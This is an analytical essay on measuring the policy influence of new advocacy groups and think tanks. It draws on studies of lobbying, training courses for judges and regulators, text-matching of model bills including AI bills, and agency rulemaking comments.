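A group's record is easier to judge if we know how often proposals succeed in general. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, followed 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, chosen at random from those on which Washington interest groups were active. Not much happened on most of them, according to a review by the Cato Institute. Policymakers have limited attention, and they tend to worry more about a change's possible downsides than its possible benefits. Defenders of existing policy often didn't need to mobilize.

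Business groups had more lobbyists and larger budgets, but resources had little relation to who won. This is mildly good news for a new organization with a small budget, though most attempts to change policy failed regardless of who made them.

The 98 issues had 214 sides, each a set of participants with the same goal, and 2,221 advocates, or about ten per side. Around 40 percent of the advocates were government officials, and about a quarter were citizen groups. A new organization that wins will therefore usually have won alongside about nine others, several of them in government.

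When policy did change, it sometimes changed a great deal. The permitted sulfur content of gasoline stayed about the same for years, until the Environmental Protection Agency cut it by 90 percent. Because so much depends on rare events like this, a group may win no policy changes in five years and still have been a good investment. A single victory is also weak evidence that the group will win again.

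Data on federal policy in general give a rough base rate for how often proposed changes are adopted. Between 1981 and 2002, pollsters asked Americans nationwide about 1,779 proposed policy changes specific enough to check afterward. When the public and interest groups were evenly divided, about 30 percent of these changes happened within four years. Support from powerful interest groups raised the predicted chance to 47 percent, and strong opposition lowered it to 16 percent. Even proposals with strong support from both interest groups and affluent Americans succeeded only 56 percent of the time.

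The sample behind these figures leaves out most technical rules because pollsters ask about prominent proposals. The interest groups counted had a reputation for power and came largely from *Fortune* magazine's rankings, so they are poor stand-ins for a three-year-old nonprofit. The preferences of the public, the affluent and the interest groups together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

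Suppose a new group backs ten proposals that would each have a 30 percent chance of passing without its support. If the outcomes are independent, four or more would pass about 35 percent of the time even if the group had no influence, though the group might present four successes as a strong record. A group that picks popular proposals could have a much better record and still have changed nothing.

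### How much data a new field would need

All these methods estimate averages, which may be a poor guide when a few organizations have most of the impact. If one free-market think tank had caused its state to abolish a 5 percent income tax and the other 50 had achieved nothing, the average effect across the states would be about a tenth of a percentage point. Leeson and colleagues' estimates are far too imprecise to detect an effect that small, even though abolishing the tax would be an enormous success for that think tank.

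More modest effects are also hard to detect. Suppose legislatures pass a law in 20 percent of technology policy areas without a new group and in 25 percent of areas with one. On average, one group in twenty causes a law, which could easily justify what donors spend on all twenty. Even if a researcher could assign groups to areas at random, she would need about 1,100 areas with a group and 1,100 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. In practice she would need more because founders choose their own areas, and the 2025 list of AI policy organizations had only about 40 to study.

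Following individual bills, as Olzak and colleagues did, can yield thousands of observations, and state legislatures now consider enough AI bills to make this possible. But bills in the same session share a legislature, a governor, a news cycle and often lobbyists. A thousand bills from one year may therefore provide little more information about a new organization's influence than a few dozen bills from different states and years.

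## Experiments and natural experiments on policymakers

The comparison of state think tanks found almost no link with policy, and even a strong link would have been hard to interpret, because founders choose where to open. An experiment avoids this problem by selecting at random which officials an organization tries to influence. If an organization briefs a random 50 of 100 legislators, the two halves should be much alike beforehand, so a large difference in their later votes is probably due to the briefing. In a natural experiment, an accident of timing or procedure determines, almost at random, which officials are exposed to the influence.

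### An economics course for federal judges

The Law and Economics Center opened at the University of Miami in 1974 under the law professor Henry Manne. It promoted law and economics, an approach that judges legal rules largely by their costs and benefits. Two years later it started an intensive economics course for federal judges, and almost half of them took it between 1976 and 1999, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026).

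Judges matter to regulation because they can overturn an agency's actions, and the Supreme Court reviews very few federal appeals court decisions. Manne had no existing relationships with federal judges. The center attracted them by paying for a stay at a beachside hotel and inviting their families. Classes met six days a week and sometimes ran until ten at night. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two.

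Corporations and conservative foundations provided much of the money for the course. Manne once asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing what the course might do for antitrust law, and ten paid within a few weeks. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson, but one regular instructor recalled that the liberals had to teach topics where their views hardly mattered.

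The center did not turn ten until 1984, so this is one of the few studies of how a new organization affected official decisions. But the center was new only in a limited sense, because Manne had already run a similar course for law professors and the center could draw on the reputations of some of the world's best-known economists.

### How the comparison works

Judges who signed up for the economics course probably differed from those who didn't. For instance, Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend. Ash and colleagues therefore compared only judges who attended, using differences in when they took the course.

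When a judge attended depended partly on luck, because more judges applied than the course could hold from 1977 until the late 1980s. The center admitted them in the order they applied and moved the rest to later sessions. This made it harder for judges to enroll just as their views were changing. Among attendees, the party of the appointing president did not predict the year of attendance, although older judges tended to go earlier.

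The courts also assigned appeals to panels of three judges more or less at random. Otherwise, trained judges might have ended up with cases in which the agency had a weaker argument. There is evidence that four of the appeals courts did not assign panels quite randomly, but the main results hold without those four.

Suppose Judge Adams takes the course in 1979 and Judge Baker, on the same court, takes it in 1984. Adams votes against agencies in 70 percent of cases in 1976–78 and 85 percent in 1980–82. Baker, who has not yet taken the course, goes from 72 to 77 percent over the same period. Something other than the course seems to have raised Baker's rate by 5 points, and it probably raised Adams's by about as much. The estimated effect of the course is therefore 15 minus 5, or 10 points.

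Ash and colleagues did this for all attendees at once with the following equation:

$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma\,\text{Post}_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijct}$$

$Y_{ijct}$ equals 1 if judge $j$ votes against the agency in case $i$, in court $c$ and year $t$, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Post}_{jt}$ equals 1 after the judge has attended the course, so $\gamma$ is its effect. The other terms work as in the think-tank model, with $\alpha_j$ for each judge and $\alpha_{ct}$ for each court in each year.

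This design works best for the first few years after the course, because Baker eventually attends too and can no longer serve as an untrained comparison. It also uses judges who attended long ago as a comparison group, which is valid only if the course's effect on them has stopped changing. It doesn't estimate the effect on judges who never wanted to attend.

### Votes against labor and environmental agencies

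In the six years after taking the course, judges voted against federal labor agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency 15.7 percentage points more often, according to the main estimate, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 29. The estimate for the years up to 1986, when the center was still new, is 16.5 points.

The Intercept (2018) quoted an early draft that described a "sharp and sudden increase" in these votes. The final version is more cautious, because attendees' votes had already begun to shift in the three years before they took the course. This earlier shift, called a pre-trend, is a serious problem for the study. Judges who were already becoming more hostile to regulation may have found an economics course more appealing, in which case some of the later change would have happened without the course.

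Ash and colleagues reply that the pre-trend disappears when they account for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, or when they allow each judge a separate trend over time. It becomes insignificant when they adjust for gaps in the data or for how judges voted before the course. None of the other outcomes they studied in the appeals courts has a similar pre-trend. These replies help, but adjusting for earlier votes tends to shrink a pre-trend more or less by construction, and Ash and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out the problem.

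The result also depends on how they weight the votes. Their main method gives each judge equal weight in each year, so a judge's only labor case in 1980 counts as much as another judge's ten cases that year combined. If every vote counts equally, the estimated effect is −0.8 points, with a range of about −6 to +4, which is far below 16.

They attribute this partly to timing. They argue that weighting votes equally gives too much influence to the later years, when courts heard more cases and the effect was smaller. But timing explains less than it seems to, because about 78 percent of the votes in the main sample date from before 1987, and the estimate for those years is hardly larger than the estimate for the whole period. Capping the largest weights, as a compromise, gives an estimate of 11.5 points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

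Two other checks weaken the result less. Controlling for the characteristics that predict when judges attended lowers the estimate to 14.3 points, which is no longer significant. Including the judges who never attended gives a significant estimate of 10.4 points, although Ash and colleagues consider those judges a poor comparison group.

Across all judges, 87 percent of the votes in these cases count as votes against the agency. A judge at that average could rise by only 13 percentage points, so an increase of 16 must come from judges who started lower. The 87 percent figure is also surprisingly high, since appeals courts in this period usually upheld agencies. Ash and colleagues used a computer to classify the votes, and the classifications may reflect something other than whether the agency lost.

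### What else changed

In the six years after attending the course, judges' written opinions also moved about a third of a standard deviation closer to the vocabulary of law and economics, as we would expect if the course worked by teaching economics. The effect was larger in courts where few colleagues had attended, which suggests that teaching has more effect when the ideas are still unfamiliar.

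Over judges' whole careers, the difference in language disappears. Other judges caught up, some by taking the course later and some perhaps through law schools, clerks and colleagues. So part of the center's effect seems to have been to bring economic reasoning to some judges a few years before they would have met it elsewhere.

Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison after taking the course. The data begin in 1992, when the center was eighteen years old, so the result is about an established organization. It is still useful because the estimates show no change in sentencing before judges attended.

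The final version of the study by Ash and colleagues does not support some claims in earlier drafts. A 2017 draft reported that judges with trained colleagues also began to use more economics language, but the final version finds little evidence of this. The abstract of a later working paper listed laxer antitrust decisions among the effects, but the final antitrust estimates come from only about 100 cases and are mostly too noisy to interpret.

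Ash and colleagues also suggest that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect on conservative votes in economics cases by the 40 percent of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point estimate has a 95 percent range of about −9 to +19, so the same calculation gives anything from a moderate reduction in conservatism to more than a third of the rise.

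The course probably made some judges less favorable to regulators. The true effect on votes is more likely below 16 points than above it, given the pre-trend and how much the result depends on the weights.

Even if the estimate is correct, any one vote against an agency by a judge who took the center's course would probably have been the same without it. In 1993, for example, Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected an EPA plan to make local producers pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. If the course raises such a judge's rate of voting against agencies from 74 to 90 percent, it changed 16 of every 90 votes against an agency, or about 18 percent. The share of changed rulings would probably be smaller, since the other two judges on a panel can decide a case without the third.

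### A day of finance for utility regulators

State utility commissions decide how much profit gas and electric companies may earn on their shareholders' money. *The Utility of Finance* (Azgad-Tromer and Talley, 2017), a preliminary draft, examined more than 800 decisions from 2005 to 2016 and found that commissions did not follow the standard finance theory that investors should earn more when a company is riskier. They often allowed exactly 10 percent. The gap between the returns they allowed and the return on safe government bonds grew by about 2 percentage points over the period, even as utilities became less risky.

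A training program at the University of Colorado provided a natural experiment. From 2004 it ran a week-long summer workshop on economics for commissioners and their staff, and in 2008 it added a full day on finance. Commissions chose whether to send anyone, so those that did may have differed from those that didn't. Some commissions attended only before 2008, and they make a better comparison group than those that never attended because they had also wanted training.

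The estimates imply that commissions with finance training allowed lower returns than other commissions did. For a utility with a predicted extra return of 3 percentage points, the difference is 0.2 to 0.3 points, or $2 million to $3 million a year for each $1 billion of shareholders' money. For a utility so safe that theory predicts no extra return, the difference is up to about half a point, but only two of the eight estimates of it are statistically significant at the usual level.

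The course mainly taught regulators to match returns to risk, but there is no clear evidence that they got better at it. They may just have learned that the returns they allowed were generous. Talley taught the finance day every year, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, the program was only four years old when it added the finance day, and six hours of teaching may have changed real prices slightly, which would be a good result for a small organization.

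### Telling mayors about research

The best evidence that information alone can change policy comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. In Peru, for example, such letters had raised tax compliance by 10 percent.

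Between 15 and 24 months later, researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such reminders. In the control group, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. Because only the invitations were random, a fair comparison includes the invited mayors who stayed away. The effect of 10 percentage points among mayors who attended is equivalent to about 4 points across all those invited. Assuming the invitation had no effect on mayors who didn't attend, the session led roughly 33 more municipalities to send reminders, which is a lot for 45 minutes of each mayor's time.

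The research itself may not have persuaded the mayors. Some may not have heard of the letters before, and a plain recommendation might have worked as well. But in a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that the officials were interested in evidence. They gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a single study on early childhood programs. Most changed their beliefs afterward, though about a quarter did not.

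Reminder letters are an easy case because they are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial. The messengers also had advantages most new organizations lack, since thousands of municipalities belonged to the association and the researchers came from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors might respond differently to a local think tank.

### Lobbying legislators

Experiments with legislators come closest to what most policy groups do, and their results conflict. In a field experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails made legislators more likely to vote for the bill. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, cite his study as evidence that lobbying influences behavior but describe lobbying's effect on policy outcomes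 as contested.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether lobbyists' expertise changes legislators' positions. They ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, used two public measures of legislators' positions, and found no evidence that it does.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A legislator learns from a supporter's email what some voters want, which bears on the next election. She learns from expert advice what a bill would do, but she may already know that or may not consider it decisive. This puts a new think tank at a disadvantage, because it usually has more expertise than voter support to offer.

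The differences from the other experiments are larger:

| What officials received | Who received it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| An economics course of two weeks or more | Federal judges with life tenure | One of three votes in a case |
| One day of finance lessons | Utility commissioners and their staff | The return a utility may earn |
| A 45-minute session on research | Brazilian mayors | Whether to send cheap reminder letters |
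| Emails from a bill's supporters | New Hampshire legislators | One of many votes on a bill |
| Expertise from lobbyists | Legislators in two states | A public position on policy |

Lobbyists seldom get two weeks of anyone's attention. Mayors in Brazil can do a lot on their own, whereas a legislator who changes her mind still has to persuade colleagues. Judges with life tenure, unlike legislators, don't have to explain a vote to party leaders or donors. Probably nobody was lobbying the mayors against reminder letters, while a contested bill has organized opponents who offer competing information.

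Experiments on legislators can also miss a useful effect, because legislatures are small. Suppose a lobbyist briefs 75 of 150 legislators, and about half of each group would support the bill anyway. The difference between the groups will have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Combining four experiments of this size would reduce it to about 8. Even then, the experiments would probably miss the effect of a briefing that wins over one legislator in twenty, which could decide a close vote. New Hampshire is a convenient place for such research because its House has 400 members.

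It is easier to study whether a group gets a meeting than whether it changes a vote. In another experiment, a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen set of offices about the donations. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. A new group set up as a charity can't give to campaigns, so it may struggle to get meetings where it could offer its expertise.

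### From one tool to a whole organization

Each of these studies tests one tool, such as a course, a briefing or an email campaign. An organization chooses among many tools and decides when and on whom to use them. It would rarely pick legislators at random, as an experimenter does. A sensible organization concentrates on the few legislators who are undecided and important, so the average effect of a briefing may understate what it can achieve.

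The effect of winning votes on whether a bill passes also varies widely. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100. It has 47 firm supporters and 43 firm opponents, and each of the other 10 members has a 40 percent chance of voting for it. If they decide independently, the bill passes 62 percent of the time. A campaign that raises each undecided member's chance to 50 percent increases the bill's chance to 83 percent. But if the bill has only 41 firm supporters and 10 undecided members, the same campaign barely changes its chance of passing, because all 10 would have to vote for it.

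Experiments can also exaggerate an organization's effect. The control group usually gets no briefing, but in real politics another organization might have given a similar one, so the briefing would make less difference. Opponents who ignored a small trial may also respond to a large campaign.

None of these experiments concerned an emerging technology. Officials may have few settled opinions about one, and the judges' course changed their language most where the ideas were least familiar. This is some reason to think that early briefings on AI could matter more than the lobbying results suggest. But technology companies can quickly send their own experts, which could reduce the briefings' effect.

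A new group could measure its influence by running its own trial. If it has time to brief only 60 of 120 legislative offices, it can fill some of the places by lottery, then compare the votes or amendments of members whose offices were drawn with those of members whose offices were not. It could not choose those offices itself, which may be why groups seldom run such trials.

Testing whole organizations is much harder because there are so few of them. Suppose a donor had 40 equally promising applicants, each working in a different policy area, and funded 20 chosen at random. The experiment would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20 to 60 percent in the share of areas where a law passes.

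## Tracing organizations' words into bills and laws

A group that wants a law usually puts its ideas in writing. If its sentences later appear in a statute, that is stronger evidence of a link between the group and the law than a meeting or a phone call. Many groups make copying easy by publishing model bills, ready-made legislative text that lawmakers can introduce as their own.

### How text matching works

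The simplest software splits each document into short overlapping sequences of words and counts how many appear in both. Suppose a privacy group's model bill has two sentences:

- "A data broker shall register with the attorney general before selling any personal information."
- "This act shall take effect on the first day of January."

A state senator introduces a bill with the same two sentences, except that data brokers register with "the secretary of state". The group's first sentence has 14 words and therefore 12 three-word sequences, starting with "a data broker" and "data broker shall". The second has nine. An unrelated bill on fishing licenses takes effect on the same date.

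| | Registration sentence | Effective-date sentence | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator's bill | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Fishing bill | 0 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 21 (43%) |

The fishing bill looks like a partial copy because of boilerplate, the standard phrases that appear in bills on every subject. If the software ignores the second sentence because thousands of other bills contain it, the senator's bill still matches 67 percent of the remaining sequences and the fishing bill matches none.

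Counting sequences exaggerates the effect of small edits, because changing one official's title broke four of the 12. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a method that biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It finds the highest-scoring stretch of similar text, allowing for changed and missing words. Suppose each matching word adds two points and each changed or missing word subtracts one. The first seven words of the registration sentence score 14. Continuing to the end subtracts three points for the different official but adds ten for the last five words, so the whole sentence scores 21 and counts as a single match.

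Linder and colleagues applied this to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Comparing every possible pair would have taken too much computing power, so they compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones. They then adjusted each score for boilerplate:

$$S^{*} = S\,(1 - \bar{c})$$

Here $S$ is the original score and $\bar{c}$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average similarity between the matching passage's vocabulary and that of 1,000 other matches chosen at random. A match with an original score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.3 has an adjusted score of 70.

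They tested the method against the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of bills on the same policy. Pairs with high scores were usually on the same list, so a match is good evidence that two bills propose similar policies. But most pairs on the same list did not have high scores, so the lack of a match is poor evidence that the policies differ.

The researcher must also find out who wrote first. If the senator filed her bill in January and the group published its model in March, the group may have copied her. But the group could have sent her a private draft in December, or both could have copied an older law from another state.

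### ALEC's model bills

The best-studied model bills come from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. Its members include companies, which pay most of its costs, and state legislators, most of them Republicans. Together they draft model bills on subjects from taxes to prisons.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied which states enacted ALEC's model bills, using an internal ALEC scorecard rather than text matching. The scorecard listed 231 state laws based on ALEC's models in 1995, including 21 in Virginia, while the median state had three.

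He combined the scorecard with a survey of state legislators from the same year. ALEC did best where legislators spent little time on policy compared with campaigning and helping constituents. With other characteristics held constant, his model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most.

Individual legislators followed the same pattern in the ten states with suitable records. Those who led no committees took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, while those with at least three leadership posts, who usually had more staff, took 7 percent. Among the most conservative legislators, the shares were 35 and 10 percent. One Oregon legislator who valued ALEC's help had two staff members outside the session, his wife working half-time and an aide working three days a week.

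This gives some reason to think that ALEC's drafts changed which laws passed. A legislator with almost no staff might not have produced a similar bill without ALEC's draft, whereas a committee chair could have asked her own staff for one. But Hertel-Fernandez says he can't show what legislators would have enacted with more resources. States with part-time legislatures also differ from others in many ways, and he had only one year of data.

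ALEC was 22 years old in 1995, and it offered legislators research, witnesses and subsidized conferences as well as draft bills. A new organization can publish a model bill in its first month but can't match ALEC's relationships with legislators. ALICE, a library of liberal model bills that started in 2012, had no member legislators and much less money than ALEC. Hertel-Fernandez thought it was hardly a counterweight.

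*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, later used text matching to compare nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC model bills with state legislation from 1995 to 2013, looking for shared concepts as well as shared wording. It estimates that 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws came from the models, or about 0.8 percent of all bills introduced and 0.7 percent of all laws. Bills based on the models passed at about the same rate as other bills, or slightly less often. This suggests that a ready-made draft did not greatly improve a bill's chances, although ALEC's proposals may also have been more controversial than most. The models may have helped legislators introduce bills more than pass them.

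These estimates average 83 laws a year, whereas ALEC counted 231 in 1995 alone. Hertel-Fernandez looked for the listed laws in ten states and found nearly all of them, so ALEC didn't simply invent its total. The gap may exist because 1995 was an unusually good year for ALEC or because the leaked collection lacks some older models. Either way, totals for "copied laws" depend heavily on who counts them and how.

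### Copied bills in every state

In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic published a two-year investigation of model bills from all kinds of organizations. Their software searched nearly a million bills from eight years and found at least 10,000 that lawmakers had copied almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of these became law. The true number based on models is higher, because the search missed bills that used the same idea in different words. Tommy Thompson, a former Wisconsin governor, once said that as a legislator he would take ALEC's ideas home, "disguise them a little bit", and call them his own.

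Sponsors often knew little about where their bills came from. Of more than 50 whom USA Today interviewed, half knew that they had sponsored a model bill. Another 20 either didn't know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill, and five insisted that the work was their own despite long passages of nearly identical text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He was the main sponsor of only one, and had joined the others after reading short memos that didn't identify who wrote the bills. A new group that lists 30 co-sponsors for its bill may therefore have persuaded very few of them.

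Interviews sometimes reveal more about influence than matching text. Joe Haveman, a Michigan state senator, sponsored a bill to protect the packaging company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims. He agreed with the bill but said it had nothing to do with his own passions: "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it." If that is accurate, he wouldn't have written such a bill himself. The bill probably wouldn't have been introduced without the lobbyist who approached him, but it might have been introduced without Haveman, since the lobbyist could have tried another senator.

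A model bill that passes widely can also change little in practice. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, promoted a "Right to Try" bill to give terminally ill patients access to experimental drugs. It passed in 41 states, and Congress enacted a version in 2018. But patients had been able to get such drugs since the 1970s, and the Food and Drug Administration was already approving more than 90 percent of requests.

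The opposite happened in Wisconsin, where legislators introduced a nearly word-for-word copy of Goldwater's model bill on campus speech. The bill failed, but the state adopted its ideas in new university rules. A count of copied laws would include Right to Try 41 times but omit Wisconsin's rules.

### Templates in AI bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched for copied text in 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared each bill with three model bills: one from ALEC, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one that the software company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted. They classified a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in the bill.

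| Source of the model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 bills, or only 1.4 percent of the total, matched a model. They are introduced bills, not laws. The closest copy was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The American Civil Liberties Union, which co-produced the study, had endorsed that bill.

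The count of matching bills alone doesn't establish who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four of the matching bills are from 2023. The committee may have borrowed from those bills, or the model and the bills may both draw on earlier legislation. Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, so lawmakers may instead have added the model's language later.

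The choice of threshold also affects which bills count as matches. Reporters had earlier identified six state bills that resembled Workday's model legislation. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these, but a Connecticut bill fell below their threshold, and they found an additional match in Oklahoma. They also shortened bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around AI-related terms, which may have removed some copied text.

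None of the three templates came from a new think tank or advocacy group, so the study can't show how often lawmakers copy from such groups. It does show that these three prominent templates account for very little of the text in AI bills. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper covering more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, similarly reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions, although bills within a state often repeat each other. A shared definition is weak evidence of influence because drafters routinely reuse definitions to keep laws consistent. It would be stronger evidence if lawmakers had disagreed about that definition, for example because it determined which companies the law covered.

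According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, a Massachusetts bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI reproduces the text that California adopted, though most similar bills in other states add provisions of their own. If a new group helped write California's law, its words would appear in the Massachusetts bill even if it had never spoken to anyone there. The group could fairly claim some indirect influence, but the match would not be evidence that it campaigned successfully in Massachusetts.

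### Whose research officials cite

If a think tank publishes reports rather than model bills, its influence may show up in citations instead of copied sentences. *Getting the message across* (Lerner, 2018) studied think tanks' citations and testimony in Congress, work that began in Lerner's dissertation, *Using Ideas As My Maps*. He estimated the ideology of 133 think tanks from their board members' campaign contributions and concluded that think tanks position themselves ideologically to gain influence.

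Lerner expected more ideologically extreme think tanks to be cited more often in Congress but to testify less, because members can easily quote a friendly report in a speech, while a witness has to appear to be an expert. He also argues that one more witness rarely changes much because each party calls its own experts. If he is right, a new think tank's first appearance before a committee is a small achievement, although a party with no experts at all would be at a disadvantage.

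The dissertation also matched hearing testimony against the text of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act and three other major financial bills. Matching text comes closer to testing influence than counting citations does, because a researcher can check whether a phrase entered a bill after a witness used it. But witnesses often comment on drafts already circulating, so the committee may have used the phrase first.

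Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, examined citations on a much larger scale, using about 2 million policy documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations produced from 1998 to 2021. When government documents cited work that drew on scientific research, that work came from think tanks more often than from any other source. In Congress, think tanks' share was nearly 58 percent. For work that cited no science, government organizations mostly cited each other.

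Some of this is really university research. For example, Kim and colleagues count the National Bureau of Economic Research as a think tank, but it mainly distributes papers by academic economists.

Citations also depend on which party is in power. The odds that a House committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50 percent higher when Democrats controlled the chamber, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20 percent lower. Like the growth of think tanks under polarization, this suggests that members look for research that supports what they already want. A new think tank's citations may jump after an election even if its work has not become more persuasive.

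Being new seems to be a smaller disadvantage here than in Grossmann's data on agencies and courts. With revenue, output and other characteristics held constant, think tanks that were thirty years older received roughly 13 percent more citations from other think tanks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But being cited by other think tanks is different from being cited by officials, and left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks mostly cite their own side. The study maps who supplies policy knowledge but does not test whether any of it changed a law.

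### A draft off the shelf

Suppose ten states pass data-broker laws that copy a new group's model bill. In seven, the sponsors had already promised a law and had another organization's draft available, but they chose the new group's version because it was shorter. In the other three, nobody was working on the issue until the group arrived. A researcher who relied on a text search would credit the group with all ten laws, although the group caused only three.

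It may still have changed the content of the other seven. To find out, a researcher would compare the law, clause by clause, with the drafts the sponsor could have used instead. A clause in the law that appears only in the group's draft is better evidence of an effect than ten pages that every draft shares, though the committee might have added something similar on its own.

Text matching can also miss a group's effect entirely. If the group persuades a governor to support a register and the governor's lawyers write the bill, the group may have caused the law without writing any of it.

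Copied text will probably become weaker evidence of influence as AI makes drafting easier. A legislator's aide can now ask a language model to reword a model bill, which would hide the copying from most software. The aide can also ask for a bill from scratch, so a group will have a harder time arguing that a law would have failed without its draft.

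## Comments to agencies and the rules that follow

Federal rules leave a fuller record than statutes do, because the published comments show what each organization asked for before the text changed.

### Scoring comments against the final text

In an imaginary example, a proposed rule would give data brokers 45 days to delete a person's records on request. A new privacy group asks for 15 days, an industry association asks for 90, and the final rule allows 30. A coder comparing the texts would record a move toward the privacy group's position.

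When a rule draws dozens of requests, coders can judge whether it became stricter or looser overall, or check the main requests one by one. In one study, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee had coders do both for 40 rules from four agencies, using almost 1,500 comments. The rules tended to move in the direction the comments favored, and specific recommendations from interest groups often appeared in the final text. But Yackee (2018) acknowledges in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that most research of this kind looks for patterns in existing records, which makes it hard to make firm claims about causes.

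The privacy group's score could overstate its effect. The agency may have wanted 30 days all along and proposed 45 so that it could look responsive later, or a state attorney general may have made the same request with better data. The score can also miss an effect. If the agency was about to give in to the industry and the group's comment persuaded it to stay at 45 days, the coder would find no change.

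Agencies revise many provisions whether or not anyone asks them to. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided EPA rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and used AI to match comments to them. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, and 51.5 percent of the rest. A group that asks for changes to ten provisions could therefore expect about five to change even if the EPA never read its comment, though not necessarily in the way it wanted.

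Much of the gap between 69 and 51.5 percent may arise because some rules both attract more comments and change more. Within a single rulemaking, the estimated effect of heavy commenting is equivalent to a rise from about 52 to 62 percent, but the 95 percent range is 47 to 75. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, which suggests that comments are not the main reason rules change. But Fan and Yao could analyze only about a third of the comments on these rules. Many of the others were PDF attachments, which organizations often use for their most detailed arguments.

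How much a rule changes also depends on what counts as a change. Andrew Leahey reports in the Yale Journal on Regulation that only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule, but he notes that an agency can reword an obligation and keep its substance. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looks at rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. A group can therefore get many of its requests accepted without changing what any company has to do.

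### Business commenters and everyone else

The best-known result in this field is that businesses get more of what they ask for than other commenters do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* uses a larger, more recent sample, and its results are less clear-cut. Judge-Lord hand-coded about 10,000 comments from organizations that made concrete demands on 182 randomly chosen rules between 2005 and 2020.

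| Type of organization | Comments | Rule changed as requested |
|---|---|---|
| States | 294 | 50% |
| Trade associations | 894 | 45% |
| All nongovernmental organizations | 6,096 | 27% |
| Environmental groups | 130 | 18% |
| Individual businesses | 1,911 | 13% |
| Tribes | 179 | 9% |
| Local environmental justice groups | 78 | 4% |

Trade associations did much better than nongovernmental organizations, but individual businesses did worse. Together, businesses and trade associations succeeded about 23 percent of the time, slightly less often than nongovernmental organizations. These raw success rates don't account for how much each commenter asked for, and many of the comments may be about a few heavily contested rules. Even so, the earlier result looks less general given these rates.

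Groups sometimes claim influence on the simpler ground that the agency mentioned their comment when it explained the final rule. Alexander Love tested this measure in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), using 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, and found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his work as showing that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

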